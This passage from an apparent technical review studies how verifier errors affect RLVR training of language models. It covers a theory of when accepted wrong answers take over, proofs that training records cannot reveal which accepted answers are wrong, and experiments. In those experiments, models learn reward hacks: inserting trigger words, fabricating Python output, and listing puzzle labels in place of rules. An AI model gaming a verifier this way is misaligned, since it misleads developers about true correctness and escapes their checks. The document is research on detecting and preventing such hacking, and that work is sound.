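correct examples and as many wrong ones. For an error of 10% with 95% confidence, that comes to about 3,500 of each when $J$ is 0.5 and about 88,000 of each when $J$ is 0.1. The poorest verifiers therefore need the most labelled data.

Both corrections also assume that errors are random, at least within a task. Systematic errors break this assumption. The tolerance fault in Xin's audit let through 16% of off-by-one answers, all on tasks with large reference numbers. If we set the false-positive rate to 0.16 and assume no false negatives, the backward correction gives an accepted response a reward of 1 and a rejected one −0.19. On the tasks with large numbers, an off-by-one answer still gets the same reward as a correct one.

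More generally, a correction based only on the verdict and average error rates cannot separate two responses with the same verdict. When El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of rates for all tasks with Dr. GRPO, the corrected advantages are the original ones divided by $J$. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, which helps against random errors, but doesn't change which responses in a group the update favours. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

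### When J changes with the task and the model

The equation for $p$ applies to one task at a time, and a verifier with a high average $J$ can still have a negative $J$ on some tasks. On the task whose stored answer to 17 × 24 is 418, the verifier's true-positive rate is 0. If 5% of the model's wrong answers are 418, the false-positive rate is 0.05 and $J$ is −0.05. Training on this task alone would slowly teach the model to answer 418. What a real model learns from other tasks can counteract this, but the equation leaves out such interactions.

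$J$ can also fall during training even if the verifier stays the same. Suppose that half of a model's responses to a task are correct, 49% are ordinary mistakes that the verifier rejects, and 1% use a shortcut that it always accepts. The false-positive rate is $1/50$, or 2%, and if there are no false negatives, $J$ is 0.98. As training removes the ordinary mistakes, the shortcut makes up more of the remaining wrong responses. Once all of them use the shortcut, the verifier accepts every wrong response, so the false-positive rate is 100% and $J$ is 0. A high $J$ at the start of training therefore doesn't show that it will stay high. Rad and colleagues' equation allows the error rates to change over time but doesn't predict how they will change.

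With some real test suites, training may similarly fail to remove wrong programs that the tests accept. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined weak suites that still had a positive $J$. As the theory predicts, the share of accepted wrong programs didn't grow in any of three model families. But it clearly declined in only one and stayed flat in the other two. If the suites' errors had been random, training should have been able to remove these programs.

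### When accepted wrong responses take over

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study what happens among the accepted responses. They divide responses into correct ones, wrong ones that the verifier accepts (which they call hacks), and rejected ones. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, and that training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance probability, meaning the change to the model's parameters that raises that probability fastest.

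Let $P_C$, $P_W$ and $P_R$ be the probabilities of a correct response, a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a rejected response. The acceptance probability is $a = P_C + P_W$, and the share of accepted responses that are wrong is $q = P_W/a$. The reward depends only on $a$, so lowering $q$ without changing $a$ does not increase it. Whether $q$ grows depends on how the model's parameters link the three probabilities.

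For each group, let $s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely. The accepted-wrong share grows exactly when

$$(s_W - s_C)\cdot(s_C - s_R) \;+\; q\,\lVert s_W - s_C\rVert^2 > 0$$

Moya and colleagues call the left-hand term leakage. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted-wrong responses over correct ones. For example, suppose correct programs tend to be shorter than rejected ones, and programs that hard-code the expected outputs are shorter still. A general shift towards short programs then favours the hard-coded ones most. Leakage can also be negative, which holds down the share of accepted-wrong responses.

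The right-hand term, hack bias, is never negative and is proportional to $q$. Accepted-wrong responses contribute to the gradient according to how common they are, so with everything else equal, training pushes harder towards them as they become more common.

A rising $q$ doesn't always make the model less accurate. The probability of a correct response is $a(1-q)$, which can increase if acceptance rises quickly enough. Correctness falls when

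$$a\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{da}{dt}$$

that is, when the shift towards wrong responses among the accepted ones outweighs the gain from having more accepted responses. Moya and colleagues prove that training produces a period of rising reward and falling correctness if and only if this holds at some moment.

### A case with three answers

The simplest example has one question and three possible answers, one correct, one accepted but wrong, and one rejected. The model gives each answer its own logit $\theta$, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities by making each one proportional to $e^\theta$. Following the gradient of $a$, the logits of the accepted answers change at the rates

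$$\frac{d\theta_C}{dt} = (1-a)\,P_C, \qquad \frac{d\theta_W}{dt} = (1-a)\,P_W$$

The difference between these logits is $\log(P_W/P_C)$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{P_W}{P_C} = (1-a)(P_W - P_C)$$

The accepted-wrong share grows if $P_W > P_C$, or equivalently if $q > 1/2$. The accepted wrong answer earns the same reward as a correct one, so whichever is more common at the start becomes more common still, just as the most common correct approach does in Rad and colleagues' model. GRPO's normalisation doesn't change the threshold, because with a single question it only rescales the average update.

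The table shows the results of this equation from two starting points. In both, the model initially gives the rejected answer 70% of the time and the other two answers 10% and 20% of the time. The cases differ only in which of those two is correct.

| Share of responses accepted | Correct responses if the wrong answer starts ahead | Correct responses if the right answer starts ahead |
|---|---|---|
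| 30% (start) | 10% | 20% |
| 77% | 17% | 60% |
| 99% | 7% | 92% |

If the accepted wrong answer starts out more likely than the correct one, true accuracy first rises, because training moves probability from the rejected answer to both accepted answers. True accuracy then falls below its starting value while the reward keeps rising. A developer who measured true accuracy only early in training would see an improvement.

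The threshold of one half depends on each answer having its own logit. In a language model, all responses share parameters, so leakage between them can move the threshold up or down, even outside the range from 0 to 1. Moya and colleagues also trained models on contextual bandits, one-step decision problems where the best choice depends on the input. With a starting $q$ of 0.1, correctness and reward rose together. At 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, so a starting share well below one half did not prevent a later decline. At 0.5, correctness fell throughout training.

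Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for exploitable errors under GRPO-style updates the largest gap in the field. The growth condition fills part of this gap, but it applies only to plain gradient ascent and only at a given moment. The gradients change as the model learns, so predicting a full training run would require measuring them repeatedly and knowing which accepted responses are wrong.

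### What the training record cannot reveal

In both columns of the table, the model produces the same answers with the same probabilities and gets the same rewards. A developer who sees only these can't tell which column is true. Moya and colleagues generalize this in three results about the training record, which includes every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient.

- **Detection.** The record can't show whether accepted errors exist. Training would produce the same record if every accepted response were correct, so a monitor that relies on it raises the alarm equally often in either case.
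- **Identification.** Even if a developer knows that some accepted responses are wrong, the record can't show which ones. For any accepted response, some set of correctness labels fits the record and makes the monitor's guess wrong at least half the time.
- **Selective reduction.** No adjustment to training that uses only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct responses.

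The last two proofs swap the correct and wrong labels among the accepted responses. The verifier's verdicts stay the same, so training and any adjustment based on the record also stay the same. But an update that reduces errors under one set of labels reduces correct responses under the other. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't help, because they also fit both sets of labels.

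These limits also apply to a KL penalty, which uses only the model, the reference and the verdicts. The penalty does cap the damage, because by a standard inequality the probability of an accepted error can differ from its value in the reference model by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. But the cap limits decreases in this probability as well as increases, and if training has already made the model more accurate than the reference, pulling it towards the reference can reintroduce errors.

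### How strong the worst case is

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

Regret is how much less true reward an agent collects than an ideal agent that knows the true rewards. If the true reward and its corruption can be anything, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof replaces each true reward $r$ with $1-r$ and changes the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both cases, and if it does well in one, it does badly in the other.

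Everitt and colleagues say this result isn't surprising, because allowing every corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. Much the same applies to the results on training records, which allow any labels that count the rejected responses as wrong. These include labels on which 408 is the wrong answer to 17 × 24 and an accepted 418 is right, though anyone who can multiply would rule them out. Moya and colleagues accept this point and limit their claim to guarantees that must hold for every possible set of labels. A monitor that reads a program and notices hard-coded outputs can work well, but it relies on knowledge of what the task requires, which verdicts alone don't provide.

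Everitt and colleagues also considered environments where only a limited number of states have corrupt rewards and high true rewards are easy to find. Even there, agents that used Bayesian reasoning to try to account for the corruption could have close to the maximum regret. A developer who knows that false positives are rare still needs to know something about where they occur, because an agent's search for high rewards may lead it to them.

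Everitt and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to give the agent richer information, so that it can use evidence gathered in one situation to learn about the reward in another. The other is to make the agent optimise less hard, by choosing at random among high-reward options instead of always taking the one with the highest reward. This helps when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

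### Using audits to correct training

Moya and colleagues follow the first route. They audit an accepted response to check whether it is correct, which rules out every set of labels that disagrees with the result. They then use the audited errors to estimate the gradient of $P_W$ and add a correction in the opposite direction.

Used directly, this correction can also suppress correct responses, because they share parameters with accepted-wrong ones. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance, $a$, grows. The rest leaves that growth rate unchanged at that moment, so any probability it takes from accepted-wrong responses goes to correct ones.

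The three-answer case shows how strong the correction has to be. The starting probabilities are 10% correct, 20% accepted-wrong and 70% rejected. Without a correction, $P_C$ rises at a rate of 0.018 and $P_W$ at 0.050. With a correction of strength $\lambda$, the accepted-wrong share $q$ falls if $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.54, but $P_W$ itself falls only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 5.9. At $\lambda = 10$, $P_W$ falls at a rate of 0.035 and $P_C$ rises at 0.104, while acceptance grows at 0.069, the same rate as without the correction.

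The formal guarantee assumes that audits cover every accepted error the model might produce. In practice, a developer can audit a random sample and give each error found more weight. A developer who audits a quarter of the accepted responses, for example, counts each error four times. The estimate is right on average as long as every accepted response has some chance of being audited, but it becomes noisy when audits are rare. If the verifier also rejects some correct responses, the guarantee needs a further condition, because total correctness can fall when those responses become less common.

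Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with a task of replacing digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that ended in the correct two digits. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the method audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them. The test was favourable because it had one obvious shortcut that was already common before GRPO began, so random audits were almost certain to catch it. They would be much less likely to catch a rare shortcut, and the correction can't counteract an error that no audit has found.

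## Experiments with random errors: how much noise training tolerates

To measure the effect of random errors, researchers take a verifier they trust, flip its verdicts at a chosen rate during training, and then test the model with correct verdicts. They use the same training without flips as a baseline. If every verdict flips with probability $p$ (not the $p$ used earlier), both error rates equal $p$, and $J = 1 - 2p$. The theory predicts that the model will learn at any flip rate below 50%, only more slowly. The experiments mostly agree with this, but they differ on how much accuracy a training run of realistic length loses.

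### Flipping the verdicts on a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset. Each problem has three unit tests, and a program's reward is the share of them that it passes. The model wrote 16 programs per problem. With probability $p$, the trainer flipped every test result for all 16 programs, swapping passes and failures. It made a new random draw each time a problem came up again. The table gives the average score at two fixed points late in training, on 90 other problems with correct test results.

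| Groups flipped | Runs | Late score | Change from clean (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | too wide to be useful |

The average loss stayed below 1 point at every rate tested up to 20%, was about 2 points at 30%, and grew sharply from 40% onward. At 20%, the intervals include a loss of almost 3 points. They cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, so the uncertainty for new problems is larger.

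The abstract of the paper's first version stated the result more firmly, reporting peak accuracy within 2 points of clean training at noise rates up to 15% and concluding that imperfect verification is not a fundamental barrier to RLVR. The revised text says that the runs don't establish a threshold for verifier accuracy. It also treats an earlier suggestion that mild noise prevents overfitting as untested.

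At a flip rate of 50%, $J$ is 0 and the test results carry no information, yet the average peak score was 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. This is probably because the noise didn't affect the penalty for responses without any code, which always got −0.25, so the model could still learn to finish its answer and put it in a code block. Clean training peaked at 0.900, and a minor part of that gain may also come from formatting.

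Smaller checks on other models and tasks gave similar results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 8B improved from 0.540 to 0.600 with clean rewards and to 0.603 with 30% of groups flipped. Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 0.658 on MBPP without noise and between 0.643 and 0.678 with it. Each noisy setting had only one run, so these checks can't rule out losses of a few points.

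### Why it matters which verdicts flip together

Flipping a whole group is a mild form of noise, because it keeps the comparison between responses intact or exactly reverses it. Let a group have rewards $r_i$ with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A flip replaces each $r_i$ with $1 - r_i$, so the average becomes $1-\mu$ and the spread stays the same. The new advantage is

$$A_i' = \frac{(1-r_i)-(1-\mu)}{\sigma} = -A_i$$

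This happens with probability $p$, so the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A_i + p(-A_i) = (1-2p)A_i$$

At a flip rate of 20%, four updates in five go the right way and one goes the opposite way, which leaves 60% of the clean signal on average. (The formula isn't exact for groups in which only some responses contain code, because of the fixed penalty.)

Plesner and colleagues compared four noise structures at a rate of 10%. The table shows peak scores, each from one to three runs. GLM4 9B is a model from another developer.

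| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 0.901 | 0.905 |
| All results for a problem | 0.886 | 0.900 |
| One test's results, for all 16 programs | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| One program's results, on all three tests | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The first two kinds of noise lowered performance by 0.5 to 1.5 points, and the last two lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. The average signal can't explain this difference. In the earlier example of eight responses with two correct, the advantage gap between correct and wrong responses is 2.31 with clean verdicts. At a flip rate of 10%, the gap averages 1.85 if all the verdicts in a group flip together and 1.80 if each verdict flips separately.

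A more likely explanation involves groups in which all 16 programs are correct, which should have no effect on training. Flipping the verdict for the whole group, or the result of one test for the whole group, keeps the rewards equal. But if each program's verdict flips separately with a probability of 10%, at least one correct program loses its reward in 81% of these groups. When exactly one does, its advantage is −3.87, and the model learns to avoid a correct program. These errors cancel out on average because every program is equally likely to lose its reward, but they make training more erratic. They also become more common as the model improves and more groups are entirely correct.

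A real verifier's errors may fall between these structures. A faulty test affects every program for a problem, while a model judge may change its verdict from one program to the next. A single error rate doesn't show this difference, and a result for flipped groups may not hold for a verifier that errs on individual responses.

### Replacing the tests with a model

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. Qwen3 8B reached a peak score of 0.871 when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, even as the judge's rewards rose.

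Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct work they saw, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong work, so its precision was lower. Training with the smaller judge produced a worse model than flipping 40% of groups at random, which still gave an average peak of 0.817. The comparison is rough because each judge had only one run and the training code may have handled missing programs differently. Each judge also graded a different model's output, and precision depends partly on how often that model is right. Even so, a rising reward with falling accuracy fits the theory's prediction for errors that a model can learn to trigger, but not its prediction for random flips below 50%.

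### Whether more compute closes the gap

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reaches a less optimistic conclusion. It trained two small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Verdicts on responses were flipped independently, with false-positive and false-negative rates that each ranged from 0 to 50% in steps of 10 points. The number of responses per question was 8, 16 or 32. Each model had one training run for each of the 108 combinations, lasting one epoch (a single pass through the data).

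More responses per question raised accuracy, but models with noisy verifiers still trailed those with clean ones. The study summarised the final accuracy of the 1.5B model with a fitted equation, where $G$ is the number of responses per question:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{accuracy} \approx{}& 0.508 + 0.0344\log_2 G + 0.565\,\text{FPR} + 0.577\,\text{FNR} \\
&- 0.936\,\text{FPR}^2 - 1.052\,\text{FNR}^2 - 1.978\,\text{FPR}\cdot\text{FNR}
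\end{aligned}
$$

According to this equation, going from 8 to 32 responses adds 6.9 points. Raising both error rates from 0 to 30% removes only 1.4 points, but raising them to 40% removes 17.8. Plesner and colleagues' runs had a similar pattern, with a small loss up to 30% and a steep drop after it.

The equation also predicts that raising both rates to 20% would improve accuracy by 7 points. That is probably an artefact, because a quadratic curve fitted to data that stay flat and then drop sharply tends to bulge upwards in between. The equation also can't show whether compute narrows the gap, because it has no term that combines $G$ with the error rates, so its predicted gap is the same at every group size. The evidence that the gap persists comes from the measured accuracies.

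A training run with noisy verdicts can still match a clean run if it uses more compute. In a further test with equal error rates, the 1.5B model did better with 30% noise and 64 responses per question than with clean verdicts and 4 responses. The 0.5B model could make up for 40% noise in the same way. This took 16 times as many responses per question, and a developer able to generate 64 would get a better model by using them with a clean verifier.

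These results don't refute the "rate, not fate" prediction, which applies to unlimited training time. Larger groups estimate each update more precisely, but they don't extend training. The study trained for only one epoch because the training reward levelled off well before the end. It also included a weak KL penalty, which in theory lowers the accuracy at which noisy training settles. For a developer with a fixed budget, the measured gap matters more than the theoretical limit.

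Other details of the set-up affect the size of the loss. Gupta and Joshi report that independent flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, depending on the model. Those runs used a KL penalty but no clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change the model. In a short test, restoring clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, so the noise alone may not account for the largest losses.

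### Training near the point where J is zero

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction that learning changes direction at $J = 0$. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for two epochs, with eight responses per task, no KL penalty and five runs per setting. As predicted, accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. The runs are weaker evidence about final accuracy, because two epochs may be too few for a model that learns slowly to catch up. At a $J$ of 0.3, the model finished at 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% for clean training.

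Training tolerated much more noise in maths. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the rewards, which gives a $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% with clean rewards. With 50% flipped, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi note that the rewards were flipped by question, so all the responses to a question were affected together.

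In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers, and its accuracy still peaked at more than 70%. Most of the rise from 5% therefore didn't depend on checking which answers were correct. The model could probably already solve many of the problems, and training brought that ability out. On such a task, even a very poor verifier can seem adequate, because only the last few percentage points depend on its judgments.

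Tolerance also differs between models in ways that $J$ doesn't predict. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. But the same model lost little or nothing from the noise in Plesner and colleagues' single runs on MBPP. The two experiments used different tasks and training algorithms, so the cause of the difference isn't clear.

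### Which type of error does more harm

The experiments seem to disagree about whether false positives or false negatives are worse. Rad and colleagues' model scored 1.4 points lower at the same $J$ when most of the verifier's errors were false positives. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* concludes that false negatives do more harm and recommends reducing them first. The first version of Plesner and colleagues' paper advised developers to put precision first, which means avoiding false positives.

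Plesner and colleagues have since withdrawn that advice, because their experiment couldn't tell the two types apart. For each group, it made two independent random decisions. With a probability equal to the false-negative rate, every passed test became a failure, and with a probability equal to the false-positive rate, every failed test became a pass. If only the first happens, every program gets a reward of 0. If only the second happens, every program gets 1. Either way, the rewards are equal and all the advantages are zero. If both happen, the comparison reverses. The group's advantages are therefore

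$$A' = \begin{cases} A & \text{with probability } (1-\text{FNR})(1-\text{FPR}) \\ -A & \text{with probability } \text{FNR}\cdot\text{FPR} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Swapping the two rates changes nothing in this formula. A verifier with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives gives the same training signal as one with the rates reversed. (The fixed penalty for missing code makes only a negligible difference.)

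The experiment is still useful for measuring how much scores vary by chance. It included ten pairs of settings with swapped rates. The two settings in a pair are equivalent, so any difference between their scores comes from random variation. Peak scores differed by up to 2.6 points within a pair, so a gap of that size between two single runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

The GSM8K study's evidence that false negatives do more harm than false positives depends on gaps of about that size. In its equation for the 1.5B model, a 30% false-positive rate with no false negatives raises accuracy by 8.5 points, while a 30% false-negative rate with no false positives raises it by 7.8. Both apparent gains are doubtful, and they differ by less than 1 point. The equation for the 0.5B model gives the opposite order, with a loss of 6.1 points from false positives and 2.1 from false negatives.

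The theory could reconcile these results. At the same $J$, false positives slow learning more than false negatives do while the model's accuracy is below 50%, and less once it is above 50%.

The experiments fit this pattern. Rad and colleagues' model was right about 13% of the time at the start and 21% after clean training, and false positives hurt it more than false negatives did. According to the fitted equations, clean training brought the 0.5B model to between 40% and 53% accuracy and the 1.5B model to between 61% and 68%. False positives hurt the 0.5B model more, while false negatives may have hurt the 1.5B model slightly more. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one run per setting on GSM8K. A proper test would hold $J$ fixed, flip each response separately, and repeat the comparison at several starting accuracies.

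### Errors that don't repeat

The experiments with redrawn flips can't test a verifier that makes the same mistake every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* points out that noise studies redraw their flips on every attempt, whereas a weak test suite keeps accepting the same wrong program. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong programs. If its errors are random, a model that writes the same wrong program 20 times is rewarded about twice, and the 18 rejections outweigh the two acceptances. If the verifier instead always accepts the same tenth of wrong programs, a model that writes one of them 20 times is rewarded every time, so more samples reinforce the error instead of correcting it.

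Flipping the rewards for a whole question doesn't reproduce a recurring error either, because every wrong answer to that question then earns the same reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) comes closer by replacing some reference answers with the model's most common wrong answer. In most settings, replacing up to 30% of the answers kept accuracy close to that of clean training, but a Llama model learned the wrong answers to its maths questions almost as fast as the right ones.

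## Experiments with systematic errors and simplified verifiers

Systematic errors, unlike random flips, follow a pattern that a model can learn. Researchers have studied them by adding known errors to a perfect checker, or by training a model against a simplified check while measuring its true performance with a stricter one.

### Planting errors in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the answers exactly, so the researchers could use a faulty verifier to reward the models and still track their true accuracy. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new questions, with four responses to each. The table shows how often the models answered new questions correctly after training.

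| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
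| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The format error only delayed learning. Once the models stopped using the rejected format, the verifier judged their answers correctly. Even a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English caused only a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that kept the language-detection software from recognizing the text as English. False negatives change how a model writes, but they never reward a wrong answer, so the model still has to get the sum right. However, if a verifier rejects every answer to some type of question, the model has no alternative and learns nothing from those questions.

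With the tolerance error, learning stopped at about step 50. By then, almost every answer was close enough to pass, so the rewards within each group were equal. The "Certainly" error had a similar effect. The model put the word at the start of its response and then worked through the sum as usual, so it kept its existing skill but received little training signal to improve.

These plateaus are worse than the single-attempt scores suggest. Before training, OLMo solved 75.8% of questions at least once in 16 attempts, but after training with the 10% tolerance it solved 70.4%. Untrained Qwen scored 53.3% when its answers were sampled less randomly, so part of its rise to 64–69% after training may not reflect better arithmetic.

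When the keyword was "python", accuracy collapsed. The models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, because they had no way to run it. One of these responses gave −33.0534 for the sum above, where the correct answer is 79.637. The verifier accepted the response because it contained the keyword.

The same three outcomes appeared in repeat runs with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3. But the same error can affect models differently. The "python" error did not harm an instruction-tuned Qwen model, because that model never wrote "python" during training. The tolerance error, which had caused a plateau in the base models, made the Qwen model's accuracy collapse at all but the smallest tolerance tested.

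### Conditional advantage

To explain why one keyword caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured whether responses containing each trigger tended to be correct. They call this measure conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain trigger $t$, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage response $i$ would have with a perfect verifier. A positive value means responses with the trigger are better than average.

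In the earlier example of eight responses with two correct, each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose "Certainly" appears in both correct responses and one wrong one. Its conditional advantage is

$$\frac{1.73 + 1.73 - 0.58}{3} = 0.96$$

If "python" appears only in two wrong responses, its conditional advantage is −0.58. Rewarding "python" then reinforces only wrong responses, while rewarding "Certainly" mostly reinforces correct ones.

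Egashira and colleagues tested this idea with 51 three-word phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses before training. They trained one model per phrase, with a verifier that accepted any response containing it. Four of the results show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
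| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and led to a plateau, even if they were fairly rare at first. For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the starting frequency mattered more. "Let me verify" died out because the model could earn the same reward by answering correctly without it. "Reason step by" was about twice as common at the start and took over, and the model ended up repeating its instructions without giving an answer.

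In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the drop in accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency, but the four examples don't fit a simple product. "To the result" has the largest positive product but still lost about 25 points compared with clean training, while "let me verify" has a negative product and lost less than 5.

Conditional advantage is also a less consistent guide for single words, which can appear in many kinds of response. A developer can't use it to find an unknown fault, because measuring it requires knowing the trigger in advance and having correct verdicts on a sample of responses.

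### Fewer errors with worse results

A verifier that makes fewer errors can still produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues halved a verifier's tolerance range so that it accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct one. If the correct answer is 80, a 10% tolerance accepts anything from 72 to 88, while the one-sided tolerance accepts only 80 to 88. The one-sided verifier started with a lower false-positive rate and a higher Youden's J, but it produced worse models, especially with OLMo.

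The likely reason is that the one-sided verifier pushes answers in one direction. If it accepts 84 but rejects 76, for example, training favours overestimates, and the model moves away from the correct answer. The symmetric verifier rewards overestimates and underestimates equally, so it doesn't push the model towards either.

How reliably a trigger works also matters. When the verifier accepted wrong responses containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the error at all. A made-up output then earned an average reward of 0.5, while a correct answer always earned 1. (Gupta and Joshi attribute this result to a lower conditional advantage, but that measure depends only on true correctness, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger works.)

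Some properties are also hard for a model to produce on demand. A verifier that accepted any response within a certain length range mostly just delayed learning, and its false-positive rate usually stayed below 30%. The damage was greatest for lengths near 300, about the length responses reach under clean training.

Counting errors is a poor way to choose between repairs to a verifier. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compared repairs that removed the same number of errors and found that the resulting models differed by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy.

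### Alternating with a true verifier

An accurate verifier may be too expensive to use throughout training, so Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use would help. Using the true verifier at one step in ten turned the plateaus into delays. With "python", one step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, but one step in two prevented it.

In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty verifier then accepted every response, so the training steps that used it had no effect and the models learned only from the true verifier. With "python", the faulty verifier probably rewarded made-up outputs too often for the true verifier, used in one step in ten, to counteract.

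This remedy doesn't require knowing what the fault is, but it requires a true verifier. Most training steps are still wasted once the model has learned the trigger. A developer who doesn't know whether to expect a plateau or a collapse also can't tell how often to use the true verifier.

### A checker that accepts a list instead of a rule

Simplified verifiers can contain a systematic error that nobody introduced deliberately. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studies puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Many differently worded rules can be correct, so the usual verifier only checks whether the rule labels each train in the puzzle correctly, without comparing the rule to a reference answer.

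A model can pass this check by listing each train's direction, as in "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound." The list labels every example correctly but contains no rule and can't classify a new train. Some models disguised the list as a rule, for example by calling a train eastbound if it contained car0_1 or any of several other named cars.

Helff and colleagues detect such answers with an isomorphic check, which tests the same answer on a renamed copy of the puzzle. If train0 becomes t1 and its red car becomes c1, the rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train0 fails. The check doesn't need a reference rule or access to the model's reasoning. But it only detects answers that depend on names. A long rule describing each eastbound train by its colours and shapes would pass, even if it captured no general pattern.

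To test whether the simplified verifier causes this behaviour, they trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps with the same set-up. One received rewards from the ordinary check and the other from the isomorphic check. In the first run, both scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the isomorphic score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the reward caused the shortcut, although it comes from one small model and one type of puzzle.

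Helff and colleagues also tested released models on 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, used the shortcut 368 times, and the full GPT-5 used it 4 times. GPT-5-mini never used it at the lowest reasoning setting but used it more than 80 times at the highest. GPT-4o and the other models that the researchers classed as not trained with RLVR never used it, even though most of them failed nearly all the hardest puzzles.

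The comparison between models is weaker evidence than the training experiment for the study's conclusion that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR. OpenAI hasn't published its training methods, so the study's classification of OpenAI models by whether they used RLVR is a guess. Two Olmo-3 models that were trained with RLVR never took the shortcut. Olmo-3.1, which was trained with RLVR for longer, took it 13 times, so the amount of training may matter.

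### Measuring the quality of explanations exactly

The isomorphic check in the train puzzles only approximates the real goal. By contrast, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) introduces a task where a program can compute the quality of an explanation exactly. The model must explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and only 124,416 combinations are possible. A program can therefore try them all and find the smallest sets of features that determine the decision, whatever the other features are.

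A good explanation cites the features that matter and leaves out the rest. Its score combines precision $P$, the share of cited features that matter, with recall $R$, the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation covers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

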